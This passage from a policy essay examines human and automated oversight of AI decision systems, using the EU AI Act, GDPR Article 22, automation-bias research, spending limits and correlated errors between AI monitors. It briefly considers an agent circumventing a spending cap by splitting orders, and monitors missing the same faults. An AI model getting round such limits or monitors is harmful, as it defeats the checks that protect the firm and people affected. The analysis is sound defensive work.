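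Several uses on the list are forms of allocation, including deciding who gets public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and dispatching ambulances. The European Commission's *Essential Services* makes clear that decisions to reduce or reclaim benefits also count. The software that scored Dutch parents for risk would therefore probably be high-risk today. Robodebt is less certain, because dividing an annual income by the number of fortnights may be too simple to count as AI. A private health insurer's use of AI to reject individual claims might also fall outside the high-risk category, since the list mentions pricing and risk assessment in health insurance but not claims.

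The list does not cover most of what the heat-pump maker automates, such as forecasting sales, ordering compressors or choosing between a hospital and a wholesaler. The draft guidelines also exclude software that assesses only companies' creditworthiness. The firm would come under the rules if its software sifted job applications or evaluated its workers' performance. Data Protection Report warns that if the firm itself built an agent for such work on a general-purpose model, it would take on the provider's much heavier duties.

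In critical infrastructure, the Act covers only safety components. The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* exclude software that forecasts electricity demand, predicts when equipment will need maintenance, or forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a fault in the imbalance system could mislead market participants and affect the grid's stability, but sees no direct link between the system and the harm. This is a weak reason to exclude a linked system, because linking systems makes indirect harm, like that from the duplicated sales file, more likely.

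In these examples, software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on distributing load or shutting down, but not if it detects anomalies for a human operator to check, because then it only informs the operator. This distinction is also hard to apply, since the same product could easily fit both descriptions.

Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot escape the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer, which partly answers Green's worry that a promise of review makes flawed systems acceptable. Splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules would not work either, because the Commission would judge linked components, including AI agents, by their combined purpose. Systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk are still exempt, unless they profile people. Providers assess for themselves whether their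 systems qualify.

### Later dates, and a separate path for machines

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules. Article 14 will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. Nobody can therefore measure yet whether the article makes overseers catch more errors.

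Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law, so they will largely determine what "effectively" means in practice. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then.

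The Omnibus also changed how the law treats factory machines. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the draft guidelines count AI as a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. At the heat-pump maker, this could include an AI vision system that stops a brazing robot when somebody steps into its path. But the AI Act will no longer apply directly to such machinery. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), explains that the Commission will instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

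EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace accidents, points out that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. The existing safety requirements for machines remain in force. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) says manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show compliance until specific standards for AI in machinery exist, but most of the Act's standards do not exist yet either.

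For other regulated products, the European Union can now limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where another safety law protects people equally well. This might do no more than remove duplicate paperwork, but oversight rules could also differ between products as a result.

### Credit scores and the right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law that has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and where a law permits the decision. Where the exception is based on contract or consent, people can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

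Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop. On that reading, a person must approve a decision before it takes effect, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act describes a person who can intervene or stop the system. Requiring approval encourages token approval. European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture does not count and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, but somebody still has to show that a particular approval was token.

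In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. Under that argument, neither company might have to answer for the automated part, because the bank could say its loan officer made the decision and SCHUFA could say the bank did.

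After this ruling, putting a nominal reviewer at the end of the process does less to protect the company that produced the score. It is unclear how heavily a lender must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. In the German case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If loan officers granted 40 of every 100 applications with poor scores, a court would find the case harder to decide.

The GDPR protects people, not organisations, so a household denied instalment payments by the heat-pump maker's software might be able to use Article 22, but a hospital waiting for its pumps could not.

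### Proving that the machine biased the overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act is unusual for a law because it names automation bias, a term from psychology. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how hard it is to enforce a duty concerning this bias.

Suppose a supervisor approves the order for 300 surplus compressors. To show that automation bias was the cause, an investigator would have to establish that the order was wrong, that the supervisor had evidence of this in front of her, and that she would have decided differently without the agent's recommendation. Nobody can observe that last condition. She might have made the same mistake without the agent, or she might have considered the evidence and agreed with the recommendation.

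Experiments avoid this problem by comparing groups. If supervisors approve 40% of bad orders when an agent recommends them but only 10% when they work from the raw data, the recommendation accounts for about three quarters of the approvals in the first group, though the comparison doesn't show which ones. A civil court might accept a three-in-four chance as "more likely than not", but only if the firm had run such a test on similar orders, and a firm that feared being sued would have a reason to avoid running one.

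Article 14 also requires the provider only to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, not to eliminate it. A warning on the screen might satisfy this requirement. The students in Skitka's study made just as many errors when each instruction came with the word "Verify". A supervisor can know about automation bias and still be biased, so a bad approval does not prove that the provider broke the rule.

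Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise the Act for placing this duty on providers, because the design of the system and the setting in which people use it both contribute to the bias. If Cigna's doctors really spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, a warning from the software's developer would have made little difference, because their employer set the workload.

*How to Test for Compliance* argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether a system meets a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm in minutes that a stop button exists, but finding out whether anyone would press it takes an experiment with the real staff.

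### Where to spend 320 checks

The heat-pump maker's supervisors have time for 320 careful checks a day, and 20 of the day's 20,000 decisions are faulty. If they choose the 320 at random and catch 60% of the faults they examine, a more cautious figure than the 80% used earlier, they will stop about one fault every five days.

Suppose a filter flags 300 unusual decisions a day, and 15 of the 20 faults are among them. If the supervisors check all 300 and catch 60% of the faults, they stop nine a day, nearly 50 times as many, with slightly less work. They may catch more than 60%, because one flagged case in 20 is faulty and people miss fewer errors when errors are common.

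The drawback is that nobody looks at the faults the filter misses, of which there are five a day among 19,700 unflagged decisions. If the supervisors spent their remaining 20 checks on random unflagged decisions, they would catch one of these faults roughly every eleven months. If the filter did not recognise a new kind of fault, the number of faults found might not change. Planted faults would reveal this problem only if the firm had thought to include that kind.

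The filter should also account for the stakes. A check is worth the chance that the decision is wrong, times the chance of catching the error, times the loss it prevents. Suppose the chance of catching an error is 60%, and the firm loses the full value of an order if an error gets through. Checking a $60,000 order with a 1% chance of being wrong is then worth 0.01 × 0.6 × $60,000, or $360. Checking a $50 order for screws with a 20% chance of being wrong is worth $6, barely more than the $5 the check costs. A filter that ranked decisions only by how likely they were to be wrong would send the order for screws to be reviewed first.

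People seem to prefer selective checking too. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check them all, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops were about people's experience, though, so they are weak evidence that selective checkers catch more errors.

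### Spending limits and circuit breakers

An automatic limit can stop a faulty system before anyone notices the fault. Knight Capital's runaway account had a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The account built up positions worth about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or nearly $2.5 million a second. If the positions grew at a steady rate, a limit that blocked further orders would have stopped them within about a second.

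Whether a spending limit works depends on how it is defined and where it is enforced. If the heat-pump maker requires a signature for any order above $50,000, an agent can buy $60,000 of compressors without one by placing two $30,000 orders, even if it isn't trying to evade the rule. A limit on total weekly spending per supplier would catch this. The limit should also be in separate software that the agent cannot change. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) points out that fixed rules can block a forbidden commitment even when an agent requests it.

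A speed limit, such as a cap of 100 purchase orders an hour, would give supervisors time to notice a sudden surge, but it would not prevent a single large mistake.

Stock exchanges have the longest experience with automatic stops. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers that halt all trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% breaker stopped the market four times in March 2020. On three of those days prices closed below the level at which trading had stopped, but they never fell by 13%, and nobody knows what would have happened without the pauses.

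In January 2016 China introduced a stock market circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and ended it for the day after a fall of 7%. The market crossed both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the scheme. Investors may have rushed to sell as losses approached 7% because they feared being unable to sell later. The thresholds were also so close together that a little more selling after the pause was enough to close the market. A purchasing agent that plans ahead might similarly respond to a monthly cap by ordering early, before the money runs out.

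A halt is safest where waiting does little harm. Closing an exchange for 15 minutes does modest harm, but halting the heat-pump maker's deliveries during a cold spell could leave a hospital without heating.

### Rotation, practice and better screens

Mitchell and colleagues propose, but do not test, several ways to keep overseers effective. Firms would rotate people before their attention fades, train them to recognise fatigue and give them regular work that preserves their skills. Developers would build deliberate pauses into agents so that users have to think before a consequential step.

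Some experimental evidence supports manual practice. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy published an experiment with a flight simulation much like the one in the 1993 study of complacency. Participants monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks, and at first they detected few of its failures. The researchers then had some groups do the engine task manually for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, these groups caught significantly more failures than participants who had never taken over. This is encouraging because the remedy takes little time, but the experiment lasted hours, and an office would need the effect to last for months.

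The heat-pump maker could have each supervisor write 20 orders a week from the raw sales data before she sees what the agent proposes. This would take two hours at six minutes each. It would keep her in practice, and the differences between her orders and the agent's would sometimes reveal a fault. The sequence matters because people tend to agree with an AI's suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. Baum and Laux distinguish people who judge independently of a system from people who judge through it, and only the first group provides an independent check.

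Changing the interface alone seems to help less. Faas and colleagues made six changes to the interface that their eight tutors used to review the AI learning assistant. One change let tutors filter the conversations, which made the work more stimulating. Another let them share examples with each other, and they valued the sense of community. But the tutors still doubted whether their corrections mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot remove this doubt if the corrections have no visible effect on the assistant.

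The tutors used the new interface only for the last weeks of a three-month study, and eight people are too few for statistical tests. The findings also concern how the tutors experienced the work. A more interesting task may well keep people attentive, but a separate study would need to test this by measuring how many mistakes they catch.

### Institutionalised distrust

All these measures are meant to improve the individual overseer. Laux argued in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that institutions should instead assume that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies treat politicians this way by holding elections at fixed intervals, dividing powers between institutions and letting courts review decisions.

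Laux derives six principles from this tradition. For instance, overseers should have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively and be accountable to others. At the heat-pump maker, two supervisors might separately review the largest orders, change roles every six months and write down why they approved each one. Somebody who doesn't report to the purchasing manager could then re-examine a random sample. Writing reasons takes time, and some would soon become standard phrases, but the person re-examining the sample would at least notice this.

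This approach depends on whether the people who check the overseers are independent. Good evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment with 473 of these factories in 2013. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

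The quality of a purchasing decision is harder to measure than pollution, and an auditor can't check a judgement about who deserves a pump by taking a second reading, as she can with a chimney. Still, the experiment shows that a duty that had become largely a formality could start to work when the incentives changed.

A duty to audit is less effective if firms can decide that it does not apply to them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit for bias. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for these audits at 391 employers and found 18. Many of the others may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. To claim an exemption, an employer could say that a manager makes the final decision.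 The AI Act's draft guidelines rule out that excuse, but providers still assess their own exemptions.

### AI that checks AI

Software can check all 20,000 decisions, whereas hiring enough people to do so would be unaffordable. But it is hard to know how much a second checker adds.

Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, the second also misses 10% of the faults the first missed, so 1% of all faults get past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% get past both. With 20 faults a day, one monitor alone would let through an average of two a day. Adding the second would reduce this to one every five days in the first case, but only to one a day in the second.

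Monitors that review an agent's work are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because developers train many models on similar text and with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had made them. The study measured answers to test questions, so the overlap between monitors could be higher or lower.

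A firm can estimate how often two monitors miss the same faults by planting faults for both to find. If it planted 200 and each monitor missed 20, it could check how many of the first monitor's 20 misses the second one caught. Testing each monitor separately would not reveal the overlap, because both would score 90% whether they missed the same faults or different ones.

Giving monitors different information probably helps more than buying them from different companies. Two monitors that read the duplicated sales file will both approve the compressor order, but the engineer's rule about bank deposits would catch the mistake without any AI.

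Canale's experiment also supports using simple programs where the rules can be written down. Three language models reviewed 300 invented company projects, each of which needed several reviews, such as legal and security. The models completed between 74% and 95% of the individual reviews correctly, but got every review right for only 25% to 77% of the projects. An ordinary program that applied the same written rules made no errors in 1,700 reviews, though the task was easy to automate because all the facts came in structured form. Language models may be more useful for messy documents, which the experiment did not test.

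Monitors also create work for people. If one monitor wrongly flags 2% of sound decisions, it will raise about 400 false alarms a day, more than the supervisors can check. A second monitor that flags different decisions could nearly double that number. The firm would then have to ignore some alarms, block sound orders automatically, or make the monitors less sensitive, which would let more faults through.

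### Whether a legal duty can work

Premise 4 is probably true of a duty that only requires a person to be present, sign or be aware of automation bias. Such a duty does not give the person more time, and the evidence on training and warnings suggests that awareness helps only a little. At least in the EU, the duty also leaves out most of production and allocation. For example, Article 14 would not require anyone to look at the compressor order.

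The premise is much less convincing for a duty to show results. The Gujarat experiment suggests that independent checks on the checkers can make an empty requirement useful, and the calculations for filters and limits suggest that firms could stop many more faults without hiring anyone. Calling these measures a cure would still be too strong, because in the filter example 11 of the 20 daily faults get through. The supervisors overlook six and never see the other five. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm those faults could do, which is likely to be greater if they affect hospitals than if they affect the supply of screws.

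A law could require firms to measure how many planted faults their overseers stop, publish the result and let an auditor they did not choose repeat the test. These steps are not explicit in Article 14, but its requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" could be read to include them. Laux and Ruschemeier want the official standards to draw on research into automation bias, and most of those standards are still unfinished.
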